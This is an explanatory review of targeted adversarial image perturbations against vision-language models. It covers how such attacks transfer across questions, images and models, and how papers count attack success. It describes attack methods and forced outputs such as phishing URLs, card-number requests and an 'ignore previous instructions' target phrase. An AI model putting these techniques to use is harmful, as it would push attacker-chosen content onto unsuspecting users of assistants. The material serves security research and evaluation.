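# Cross-query and cross-image transfer of targeted adversarial attacks on multimodal models

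## What a targeted attack on a vision-language model is, and what it means for it to transfer

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and replies in text. Chat assistants use VLMs to describe photographs, read receipts or answer questions about screenshots. A targeted adversarial attack on a VLM is a small change to the image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. That answer might be a web address, a false claim or a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with it".

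Suppose that someone alters a photograph in this way and posts it online. Other people download it and ask an assistant what breed the dog is, request a caption, or ask whether the scene is indoors. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) start from this situation, in which a user uploads an image with a harmless question and the attacker controls only the pixels, not the question, the operator's standing instructions or the model's weights. The attacker can prepare the image using some question but cannot know which one a user will ask. Cross-query transfer means that the altered image still forces the chosen answer when the question changes. A related property, cross-image transfer, means that the same alteration still works on a different photograph.

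### From pixels to an answer

Most current VLMs chain together a vision encoder, a connecting module and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). The vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). In the common patch-based design, explained in Vo's *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), the encoder cuts the image into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and maps each square to one vector, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. Self-attention layers then update each vector with information from the others, which combines local detail with the layout of the whole scene and means that a change to one corner of the image can affect every vector.

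The connecting module, often a small neural network, maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. The mapped image vectors have the same dimensions as the text vectors, and *CWCD* (2026), a paper on medical reports, likens them to "visual words". The language model receives these image tokens and the question tokens as one sequence, usually with the image first. It writes only text, and the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the image tokens as input that the model never has to predict.

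The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats. For an image x, a question q and an answer Y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(Y | x, q) = P(y₁ | x, q) × P(y₂ | x, q, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, q, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

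The question appears in every factor. In this standard design, the vision encoder processes only the image, so the image tokens stay the same whatever the user asks. A new question can undo an attack only in the language model, where the question tokens and image tokens together determine each output word.

### The perturbation and its budget

The perturbation, δ, is a grid of numbers that the attacker adds to the image, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any single colour value may change. Image files normally store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so they write the usual budget as 16/255.

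For a colour value of 120, this budget allows anything from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. The limit applies to each value separately (it bounds the L-infinity norm of the change), so an attack may shift every value in the picture by the full 16 at once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used such a limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and left better measures to later research. Papers commonly call changes within the budget imperceptible, but the budget limits only the size of each change, and a viewer may notice the same shift more easily in a clear sky than in grass.

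### The loss and one step of the attack

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and gradients, can express the goal as a single number to make as small as possible. For a target answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, write this loss as

L = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens of the target. Take a target of three tokens to which the model currently gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to 3.10. Most of the loss comes from the third token. Raising its probability to 0.5 would cut the total to 1.49.

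This formula uses teacher forcing, which means that the probability of each token depends on the earlier tokens of the target, whatever the model itself would have written. Without teacher forcing, the attacker would have to let the model generate an answer, then trace each pixel's influence back through the whole chain of generated tokens. Wang and colleagues say this requires too much computation to be practical and can't be run in parallel. When the attacker supplies the target tokens, the model can score all positions in one pass. Every position also gives the attacker a usable signal from the start, even while the model would still begin its answer with "The" instead of "Sorry".

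A low loss does not guarantee a successful attack. Wang and colleagues call the gap between the score of the target token and that of the highest-scoring alternative the margin. If the margin is positive at every position, a model that always picks the likeliest token will reproduce the target exactly, because each correct token means the next is predicted under the same conditions the attacker optimised for. A single negative margin makes the output depart from the target. Cross-query transfer then means precisely that all the margins stay positive when another question replaces q. The loss does not measure this, since it contains only one question.

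The usual way to reduce the loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues promoted as a standard test of image classifiers. Their version raises the loss of the correct label, whereas a targeted attack lowers the loss of the chosen answer, so each step moves down the gradient instead of up.

1. **Gradient.** The attacker runs the image and the question through the model, computes the loss and works backwards to find out, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
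2. **Signed step.** Each value moves by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step of 1/255, a value of 120 becomes 119 if its gradient is positive and 121 if it is negative. The size of the gradient plays no part.
3. **Clipping.** Any value that has left its permitted range returns to the nearest limit, here 104 or 136.

The attacker then repeats the step from the new image. After sixteen downward moves the value is 104, and a seventeenth does not change it. Wang and colleagues take 300 steps and divide the step size by ten after every 100, because they saw that a fixed step size made the attack alternate between success and failure late in the run.

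Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the best possible perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no gradient-based method would do much better. However, they worked with small image classifiers, and the conjecture looks shakier for VLMs. On Qwen2.5-VL, Wang and colleagues obtained the exact target in 27% of cases with PGD and in 86% with a rival attack built on Adam, a different gradient-based optimiser. They tested both attacks with the same question used in optimisation, so an attack can fail even when it doesn't need to transfer.

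### Three kinds of transfer

Besides the target, the loss depends on a question, an image and a model, each of which can change between optimisation and use.

In cross-query transfer (called cross-prompt transfer in some papers), the perturbed image and the model stay the same, but the user's question is new. In cross-image transfer, the attacker takes the perturbation δ optimised on one photograph and adds it to another. This is harder because δ has to work with visual content it was not optimised on. In cross-model transfer, the attacker gives the perturbed image to a model that was not used to optimise it.

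Cross-model transfer matters most for closed commercial systems, where outsiders have only black-box access, meaning they can see the model's answers but not its weights or gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers in this position. They optimise an image on a surrogate, a public model whose gradients they can compute, and then submit it to the model they want to fool.

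Terminology varies between papers. "Universal" can describe a perturbation that works on any image or, as in the attack that Liu and Lao build on, an image that works with any question. *GhostPrompt* (2026) uses "cross-image" for an attack that changes the text prompt instead of the image. The attacker tampers with a prompt that people copy from a website, and the prompt then forces a preset response whatever image they pair it with. From here on, the attacker always changes the image.

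### Forcing an answer and spoiling one

The idea that one perturbation could serve for many inputs comes from research on image classifiers, which assign each picture a label. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small perturbation that would change a classifier's label on most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures. Whenever the current perturbation fails on a picture, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it and trims the total back to the size limit. With 10,000 pictures and a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the perturbations changed the label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other pictures, depending on the network. A perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed 54% to 74% of the labels on five other networks.

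That attack was untargeted, so any change of label counted as a success. The new labels tended to fall into a few dominant classes, but nobody had chosen those classes.

Targeted attacks transfer between classifiers much less often than untargeted ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, perturbed 100 pictures against one classifier and tested them on four others. Untargeted perturbations misled the other classifiers in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label every time on the classifier they were made for, but at most 4% of the time on another.

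Part of the reason is geometric. An untargeted attack only has to push the picture out of the region that a classifier assigns to the correct label. Many directions lead out, and Liu and colleagues found that the borders of this region lie in similar places for different classifiers. A targeted attack has to move the picture into the region for one particular label. When Liu and colleagues mapped a flat slice through the space of possible images around one example, no classifier assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere on the slice, so no movement within it could have reached the rest. Optimising against four classifiers at once, with somewhat larger perturbations, raised the rate at which the fifth classifier gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46%.

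The target is even smaller for a VLM, because its output is a sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token sequences. A strict targeted attack succeeds with only one of them, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any except the original answer. This count exaggerates the difficulty, since most of the sequences are gibberish that no model would produce, but a targeted attack still has far fewer acceptable outputs. Each token is also another chance to fail. If each of ten tokens had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole target would appear only about 35% of the time.

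Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open VLMs, with one answer in each pair given to a clean image and the other to its perturbed version. The wording differed substantially in 66.4% of the pairs, but the target phrase appeared word for word in only two (0.03%). BLIP-2 accounted for a third of the pairs and its answers never changed, so the other three models' wording changed almost every time.

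The general difficulty of targeted attacks doesn't fully explain this gap. Liu and Lao first optimise an image to carry the target phrase. A separate, ready-made network then converts that image into faint noise for ordinary photographs, and they suspect that this conversion loses the exact words. Some answers contained "account number" where the target said "card number". Their figures show that a change in the model's answer is poor evidence that the attack produced the target phrase, but attacks that optimise the final image directly might succeed more often.

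### The question of 2024, and a protective use

Early work on universal perturbations studied classifiers, which have one fixed task, so there were no questions to vary. A VLM's task changes with each question, so Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, asked whether a single adversarial image could mislead a VLM under a thousand different prompts. Their strict definition of the targeted form requires the model to produce the same predefined text whatever the prompt.

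Ordinary optimisation fell well short of that. With one question in the loss and "unknown" as the target, the perturbed images made OpenFlamingo give exactly that answer in 22% of tests with other questions and instructions. The corresponding untargeted attack, which counted any changed answer as a success, reached 61%. Luo and colleagues do not name the model behind the 61% figure, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the results for classifiers, where targeted attacks also transfer less often than untargeted ones. Their own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), raises the targeted rate by optimising against harder versions of the questions.

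The target answer "unknown" could also be used to protect privacy. A person could perturb a private photograph before posting it, so that a VLM asked about the address or gender of someone in the picture would answer "unknown" each time. Like the attacker in the opening example, the photograph's owner cannot foresee the questions, but the owner has more to lose from a failure because a single truthful answer can reveal the information.

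The owner can give each photograph its own perturbation, so the protection doesn't have to transfer across images, but it does have to transfer across models because a stranger may use any VLM. Luo and colleagues found success rates near zero when they moved their images to models with a substantially different architecture, and at most 8% between the related models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Given those results, the protection would work only against the model the owner prepared the photograph for.

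## How success is counted

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that count as successes, but papers define success differently. Some require the exact target text, while others accept a few of its words, something close to its meaning, or any change in the answer. The same images can have an ASR of 95% under one rule and 13% under another, so comparing two rates requires knowing how each paper counted.

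### Four counting rules

Exact match is the strictest rule. Wang and colleagues count a success only when the answer equals the target character for character. Anyone can repeat this check and get the same result, but it rejects trivial variations. If the target is "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", an answer with "can't" fails, and so does an answer that gives the whole target and then adds more text. Liu and Lao use a little looser rule and count a success when the target phrase or a close variant appears anywhere in the reply. That suits an attacker who wants the reader to see a web address, whatever text surrounds it.

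Many attacks on closed commercial models have no target text. Instead, the attacker chooses a second picture and tries to make the model describe it rather than the one the user sees. Because a correct description can take many forms, researchers often check the answer for keywords. For *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, people labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and a language model checked which of them the answer matched. The paper gives separate rates for answers that match at least one keyword, more than half, and all of them. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a language model also chooses the keywords, and synonyms count as matches. Two keyword rates may therefore differ only because the keyword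 lists differ.

The same papers also use a judge, a language model that compares two texts and gives them a similarity score from 0 to 1. The attacked model describes both the perturbed image and the target picture, and the judge compares the two descriptions. For N test cases with scores s₁ to s_N, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) defines the success rate at a threshold τ as

ASR(τ) = 100 × (number of cases with sᵢ > τ) / N

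The M-Attack paper and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) set the threshold at 0.3, while *One Attack to Fool Them All* uses 0.5. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) instructs its judge that a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means "same general theme but different descriptions". If other judges score similarly, a threshold of 0.3 could count a description of a birthday party as a success when the target picture shows a child eating cake.

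The loosest rule counts any changed answer. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey et al., 2025) requires the exact target text for targeted attacks and any difference from the clean image's answer for untargeted ones. When it tests transfer between models and between images, however, the attacker's goal is to produce a chosen text, but the paper counts a success whenever the model fails to give the correct answer. It gives the reason that VLMs combine images and text in different ways, which makes targeted rates hard to compare. The resulting rates do not measure how often the chosen text appeared. Counting wrong answers rather than changed ones can also include errors the attack did not cause, as when a model mistakes a dog for a wolf in both the clean and the perturbed picture.

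### One answer under each rule

Suppose a photo shows a bakery and the attacker's target is "The shop is closed today." A user asks what is in the photo. The model answers "A small shop with fresh bread in the window" when given the clean photo and "A shop with a closed sign on the door" when given the perturbed one. The keywords are "shop", "closed" and "today", and a judge rates the second answer's similarity to the target at 0.6.

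| Rule | The answer to the perturbed photograph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Differs from the target | Failure |
| At least one keyword | Contains "shop" and "closed" | Success |
| All keywords | Lacks "today" | Failure |
| Judge, threshold 0.3 or 0.5 | Scores 0.6 | Success |
| Judge, threshold 0.7 | Scores 0.6 | Failure |
| Answer changed | Differs from the clean answer | Success |

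An attacker who wanted to keep customers away would probably be happy with this answer, so exact match seems too strict here. The one-keyword rule is too loose, because the clean answer also contains "shop" and would count as a success without any attack.

### How far the rule moves published rates

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reports that M-Attack's images had a 95% success rate against GPT-4o, as scored by the judge. The rate was 82% when success required matching at least one keyword, 54% for more than half and 13% for all. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same protocol to an improved attack and newer models. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the success rate was 97% by the judge and 99%, 88% and 48% by the three keyword rules. Against GPT-6 Astra, it was 60% by the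 judge and 69%, 50% and 20% by the keyword rules. The judge's rate was higher than the one-keyword rate for GPT-4o but lower for the two newer models, so no fixed correction converts one kind of rate into the other.

Raising the judge's threshold has a similar effect. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) normally uses a threshold of 0.5. At 0.8, its attack succeeds in 20% of cases on average across four models, and M-Attack succeeds in 14%.

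The success rate also depends on the judge. *Beyond Random Starts* used two language models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, to score the same descriptions, and got different success rates from them with the same threshold of 0.5. The paper's method, which starts the perturbation from a better point, raised the average score equally under both judges. The success rate rose less under the more lenient judge because most cases had already passed 0.5 without the method.

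The average score avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold, but it can hide how often an attack fully succeeds. An attack whose hundred answers all score 0.5 has the same average as one with fifty perfect matches and fifty complete failures, but only the second produces its target. Readers can tell these cases apart if a paper reports both the average and the success rate at several thresholds.

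Small samples make success rates uncertain under any rule for counting success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports that M-Attack succeeds on Gemini-3.5-Flash in 81% of cases and FOA-Attack in 84%. The 95% confidence intervals are 72–88% and 76–90%, respectively, so the three-point gap is not good evidence that FOA-Attack is better.

### VisInject: disrupting answers and delivering the target

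Liu and Lao designed *VisInject* to measure separately whether an attack changes an answer and whether it delivers the attacker's content. They start from a universal attack by Rahmatullaev and colleagues, which optimises an entire image until several surrogate models answer with the target phrase. Each step uses one question drawn at random from a pool of 60, so that the image works with many questions. The resulting image does not look like a photograph, so a user would have little reason to upload it. Liu and Lao therefore convert it into noise for ordinary pictures, using a ready-made network called AnyAttack and the usual budget of 16/255.

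The experiment used seven target phrases, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. It also used three surrogate sets, of two, three and four open models. There was one universal image for each combination of phrase and set, or 21 in all. The noise from each was added to seven pictures: three photographs (a dog, a cat and a K-pop picture), a scanned bill, and screenshots of a web page, a code editor and a chat. Every model in the relevant surrogate set then answered 15 questions about each picture, with and without the noise. Counting a model once for each set it belongs to, the total is 7 phrases × 7 pictures × 9 models × 15 questions = 6,615 pairs of answers.

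To measure disruption, a program finds the longest run of characters that two answers share, then looks for more matches on either side. The similarity is twice the number of matched characters divided by the answers' combined length, and a pair counts as disrupted if its similarity is below 0.85. The two bakery answers score about 0.61. A language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also rated how much the meaning had changed. Separately, it sorted any target-related content into three levels: "confirmed" for the target phrase or something very close to it, "partial" for the same kind of content, and "weak" for fragments of the theme.

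The last row of the table is a recalculation from the published figures.

| Model | Pairs | Wording disrupted | Meaning substantially changed | Any target-related content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 20 (0.91%) |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 7 (0.95%) |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 23 (1.56%) |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All four | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 50 (0.756%) |
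| Without BLIP-2 | 4,410 | about 99.5% | about 70% | 50 (1.13%) |

Liu and Lao say disruption is roughly 90 times as common as delivery, but they use that figure for two different comparisons. Dividing the 66.4% disruption rate by the 0.756% delivery rate gives 88. With the judge's disruption rate of 46.6%, the ratio is 62. BLIP-2 supplied a third of the pairs and no hits of any kind, so leaving it out raises every rate by half and changes neither ratio.

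A disruption rate of nearly 100% is also weaker evidence of the attack's effect than it seems, because the answers run to about 150 tokens and one different word near the start can change everything that follows. Random noise of the same strength might disrupt many answers too. Liu and Lao compare each perturbed picture only with the clean one, so their figures cannot separate the attack's effect from that of noise in general.

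The reported disruption rate rises with the number of surrogate models, from 50.0% with two to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, because BLIP-2's share of the pairs falls from half to a third to a quarter. Without BLIP-2, the rates are about 100%, 99.3% and 99.6%.

#### What the 50 hits contain

Of the 50 answers with target-related content, the judge rated 31 as weak, 17 as partial and two as confirmed. A weak rating required very little such content. For the election target, describing a picture as a collage of text containing the word "PRESIDENT" was enough. Counting only partial and confirmed cases leaves 19, or 0.29% of all pairs.

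The two confirmed cases make up the 0.030% that Liu and Lao report as verbatim. In one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked to extract all the text from the code screenshot. It copied out lines of Python from the clean version, but when given the perturbed version it described what looked like a web browser and gave the address "http://www.example.com". The same input also worked with the four-model surrogate set, which appears to account for the other case. However, the full target was "visit www.example.com", so the printed answer would have failed Wang and colleagues' character-level rule because it lacks the word "visit".

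The judge, DeepSeek, may have missed some hits. Liu and Lao had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, label 110 pairs independently, though their paper sometimes describes the labeller as human. DeepSeek missed two of the three cases that Claude rated as partial and two of the six it rated as weak, and had no false positives. Nine cases are too few to estimate a correction, but even if the true number of hits were three times the judge's count, it would be only 2.3% of the pairs.

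#### Did documents and screenshots attract the hits?

Before the experiment, Liu and Lao predicted that pictures containing text would be easier to attack, because an answer about a bill or a web page already has room for an account number or an address. They conclude that the hits clustered on such pictures. The confirmed cases fit this explanation, as do the partial ones in which the model invented payment details for the bill.

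The complete counts give little support to the idea that pictures with text produce more hits. The four pictures with text produced 29 hits in 3,780 pairs (0.77%), and the three photographs produced 21 in 2,835 (0.74%). Among the pictures with text, the bill had 13 hits, the code screenshot 11, the web page five and the chat none. Among the photographs, the dog and the K-pop picture had eight each and the cat five. Clear hits may still be more common on pictures with text, but 19 clear hits and one picture of each type are too few to tell.

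The target phrase made a larger difference. The web address and a discount advertisement produced 15 hits each, and the card-number request produced 12. The other four phrases produced eight in total, with none from an instruction to ignore previous instructions.

#### Why the result does not test the original attack

Rahmatullaev and colleagues give a model the optimised universal image itself, whereas *VisInject* gives it noise that AnyAttack derived from that image. AnyAttack was trained to carry over an image's general content, not to preserve an exact phrase. A low delivery rate could mean that the universal image never carried the phrase reliably or, as Liu and Lao suspect, that the phrase was lost when the image was converted to noise.

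This weakens their wider claim that the success rates of 60% to 80% in earlier work mix up disruption with delivery. To support it, they would need to apply both measures to the universal images before conversion. Many of those earlier rates also measure how often an image made a model ignore its safety training, which is a different outcome from repeating a chosen phrase.

#### BLIP-2's unchanged answers

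BLIP-2's answers never changed, although the model belonged to every surrogate set. Liu and Lao offer three possible explanations, starting with the one they find most likely:

- **Conversion.** AnyAttack's noise may work on the other models but lose whatever part of the universal image affected BLIP-2.
- **Compression.** BLIP-2 needs images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the test code shrinks each picture from 448 by 448, which averages neighbouring pixels and blurs the noise. The model's connecting module, the Q-Former, then reduces the whole picture to 32 tokens.
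- **Weak gradients.** The optimisation adds up the losses of all the surrogates. If the Q-Former makes BLIP-2's gradients small, the other models will decide most of the changes to the image.

They propose showing the universal image directly to BLIP-2, without conversion, but did not run this test. If BLIP-2's answers changed, the conversion would be the likely cause. If the answers stayed the same, compression or weak gradients could still be the cause.

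The paper's appendix suggests a simpler explanation, reporting that BLIP-2 merely repeats the question for both the clean and the perturbed picture. Because BLIP-2 is not describing the picture, its unchanged output is no evidence of robustness. One would have to get it to answer questions about the clean pictures before looking for the source of any immunity.

Other results count against Liu and Lao's suggestion that the Q-Former may protect models from such attacks. Luo and colleagues attacked BLIP-2 directly, using the same budget and a version with the same language model. Their Cross-Prompt Attack, optimised with five questions, made BLIP-2 answer "unknown" in 82% of tests.

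### What a sound test needs

A test of cross-query transfer needs questions that were not used in the optimisation. *VisInject* does not meet this requirement, because its 15 test questions come from the same pool of 60 that the attack used. Its low delivery rate therefore cannot be due to unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues go further and test rewordings separately from unrelated questions.

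Tests of cross-image transfer must likewise use pictures that played no part in optimising the attack. *VisInject* meets this condition because it did not use its seven test pictures to optimise the universal images.

The test should also count successes on clean pictures, because a model may give the target answer without any attack. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to make a model deny what a picture showed, with the target "No, there is nothing in the image". The success rate on clean pictures was already 22%. A rate that high for such an odd sentence suggests that this experiment used a looser rule than exact match, perhaps one that accepted any "no". On questions left out of the optimisation, an earlier attack called VMA scored 26.8%, only 4.8 percentage points above the clean rate. Wang and colleagues' own attack scored 95.6%, far above the clean rate.

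A paper has to state its success rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it. If it uses a judge, it has to give the model, its instructions and the threshold, and if it uses keywords, it has to give the lists and how many must match. Publishing the answers helps even more. Liu and Lao released all 6,615 pairs with the judge's verdicts, so a reader who disagrees with their rule can recount the successes under a different one.

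## How similarity between questions affects transfer

Standard attacks usually keep part of their success rate when the user rewords the question, but lose most of it when the user asks about something else. A single average over all new questions, such as the 22% that Luo and colleagues measured for ordinary optimisation, hides this difference. Untargeted attacks have a similar weakness. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may still answer other questions correctly about an image that was attacked using one question.

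### The three-level test

Wang and colleagues drew 100 harmless image-question pairs from each of two datasets. VQAv2 has short questions about everyday photographs, and VLGuard comes from research on VLM safety. They tested each image with eleven questions:

- **Exact:** the question used to optimise the perturbation.
- **Similar:** five rewordings by GPT-4o, which had instructions to keep the meaning and add no details.
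- **Irrelevant:** five questions taken from other images in the set.

Wang and colleagues used 1,100 queries per dataset and averaged the results over five target texts, which ranged from "None." to a 17-word apology. They counted only exact matches as successes and used the usual perturbation budget of 16/255.

One of their examples is a photograph of a hand holding a cigarette packet. The attacks used a question about the warning on the packet, with the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." Three standard attacks all made InternVL-2.5 give this refusal to the original question. The results for the rewordings differed:

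- With PGD, the model refused to say what "advisory" the packet carried, but it attempted an answer when the question mentioned a "cautionary statement" or a "health-related warning".
- With a momentum-based attack, the model never refused a rewording, but it described the packet as a box of snooker balls in one answer and as cigars in another.
- With VMA, the attack built on Adam, the model correctly read out "Smoking can kill" every time.

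None of the three attacks produced a refusal to the irrelevant questions, which were about a child's expression, a bottle and an advertisement. Exact match counts both the answer about snooker balls and the correct reading as failures, although only the first misleads the user.

### How much success the standard attacks keep

PGD uses only the latest gradient, while the momentum method (MIM) smooths the path by following a running average of past gradients. Adam also keeps running averages, but adjusts the step size separately for each pixel.

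The table shows the results for PGD. The last two columns show the success rate on new questions divided by the success rate on the exact question.

| Model and dataset | Exact | Similar | Irrelevant | Kept, similar | Kept, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% | 75% | 34% |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 13.6% | 76% | 21% |
| InternVL-2.5, VLGuard | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% | 37% | 4% |
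| InternVL-2.5, VQAv2 | 92.0% | 65.4% | 15.0% | 71% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VLGuard | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% | 46% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VQAv2 | 38.0% | 31.0% | 4.2% | 82% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-VL, VLGuard | 96.4% | 83.1% | 29.6% | 86% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-VL, VQAv2 | 98.2% | 83.6% | 25.0% | 85% | 25% |

The shares compare averages and do not track individual images, so some successes on new questions may come from images that failed on the original one. They are least reliable for Qwen2.5-VL, where PGD often failed on the original question.

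The other two attacks show the same order. Each cell below gives the success rates for exact, similar and irrelevant questions, in per cent.

| Model | MIM, VLGuard | MIM, VQAv2 | VMA, VLGuard | VMA, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.0 / 46.4 / 15.8 | 54.2 / 40.6 / 6.0 | 98.8 / 51.2 / 8.6 | 92.0 / 57.6 / 3.4 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 96.4 / 19.8 / 0.9 | 89.8 / 57.4 / 10.2 | 94.4 / 3.5 / 0.1 | 44.6 / 11.0 / 0.2 |
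| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.6 / 9.3 / 2.6 | 43.0 / 22.6 / 5.4 | 85.6 / 15.0 / 0.3 | 31.0 / 11.0 / 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96.0 / 74.8 / 18.6 | 98.2 / 75.0 / 17.0 | 98.0 / 19.2 / 0.1 | 94.0 / 11.0 / 1.0 |

In all 24 combinations of attack, model and dataset, success is highest on the exact question and lowest on irrelevant ones, but the size of the drop varies widely. When the question is reworded, PGD loses about a seventh of its success on DeepSeek-VL but almost two thirds on InternVL-2.5 with VLGuard. The four models are all open, have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and were released between 2023 and early 2025. Their results differ so much that it is hard to predict how a newer model would behave.

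#### A better fit to one question need not transfer better

On VLGuard, VMA beats PGD on the exact question for every model, but it does worse on irrelevant questions for every model on both datasets. For LLaVA-1.5, switching from PGD to VMA raises the success rate on the exact question from 69.2% to 98.8% but lowers it on irrelevant questions from 23.8% to 8.6%. The comparison is even clearer for DeepSeek-VL, because the two attacks do almost equally well on the exact question (98.0% and 96.4%) but score 19.2% and 83.1% on rewordings.

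An attacker therefore can't judge transfer by checking that the image works on the original question. Adam may transfer worse because it finds perturbations that depend on the particular words of that question, but Wang and colleagues do not test this. They say Adam makes steadier progress late in the optimisation, which explains its better exact scores but not its worse transfer.

The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the general fall. Wang and colleagues report scores for InternVL-2.5 with the refusal target twice, once when studying extra questions and once as a baseline for altered images. PGD's scores agree, but MIM's rate on similar questions is 14.2% in one report and 52.6% in the other, which puts it below PGD in the first case and above it in the second. VMA's exact rate also differs, at 94.0% in one and 67.0% in the other.

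#### The dataset matters, but not in the same way for every model

Against InternVL-2.5, PGD succeeds about equally often on the exact questions from VLGuard and VQAv2. When the questions are reworded, its success rate is 34.1% on VLGuard and 65.4% on VQAv2. The gap is similar for Qwen2.5-VL.

Shorter questions could explain this. There are fewer ways to reword "What colour is the bus?" than a longer question, so the new versions stay closer to the original. But any effect of question length is limited to some models, since LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL have almost the same rates on rewordings from both datasets and do worse with VQAv2 on irrelevant questions.

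### Why a small change of wording can be enough

The margin, the lead of the target token's score over its closest rival, helps to explain these results. In a simplified analysis, Wang and colleagues treat the model's internal state just before it picks a token as a sum of contributions from the image, the question and the remaining context. Write h(q) for the question's contribution and Δ(q) for the margin. If the user asks q′ instead of q, then

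|Δ(q′) − Δ(q)| ≤ L × ‖h(q′) − h(q)‖

where L describes how strongly the margin reacts to small changes in the state. Suppose the margin is 2 and L is 4. The target token is then safe as long as the new question's contribution lies less than 0.5 from the original's. A rewording will usually move it less than an unrelated question does, so more of the target's tokens should survive.

The inequality relies on a linear approximation, so it is more plausible for rewordings than for unrelated questions. It also includes a measurable distance between questions, but Wang and colleagues do not report it. They replace it with an upper limit based on the amount of attention from the answer to the question, regardless of the question's content. An attack they designed to reduce that attention keeps 98% of its success on irrelevant questions for InternVL-2.5 with VLGuard, so the steep fall is not inevitable.

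### Models that match images to text

Researchers have also measured distances between texts for models such as CLIP and ImageBind, which turn pictures and texts into vectors in a shared space instead of writing answers. These models score a picture and a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine built on such a model returns the pictures that score highest for a query. A classifier has a short text for each class and chooses the one that best matches the picture. An attacker can perturb a picture so that its vector moves towards that of a chosen text.

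Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, show that an existing method, the Illusion Attack, can fail when the target text changes to a similar phrase. A picture tuned to "A photo of an elephant" ranked first in a search for that phrase but far lower for "A walking elephant". A classifier also stopped classifying the picture as an elephant when the class text changed to "A huge elephant".

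A rough calculation shows why an attack aimed at one text transfers better to similar texts. Suppose the attack gives the picture a similarity of 0.8 to one text, and the rest of the picture's vector is unrelated to a second text. The picture's similarity to the second text is then 0.8 times the similarity between the two texts. Zhang and colleagues found that different texts for the same class had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.40 for search captions on the same topic. The picture would therefore score about 0.62 with another class text but only 0.32 with another caption. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports an average similarity of 0.31 for genuine pairs of pictures and captions in ImageBind, so the perturbed picture would have almost no advantage over a real match for the other caption.

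#### Aiming at several texts at once

The remedy that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose, the Proxy Targeted Attack, replaces the single target text with a set of stand-ins, or proxies. If the attacker expects searches for boats, the proxies are captions that mention boats. The attack minimises

1 − (average similarity to the proxy texts) + α × (average distance to ordinary pictures of the target)

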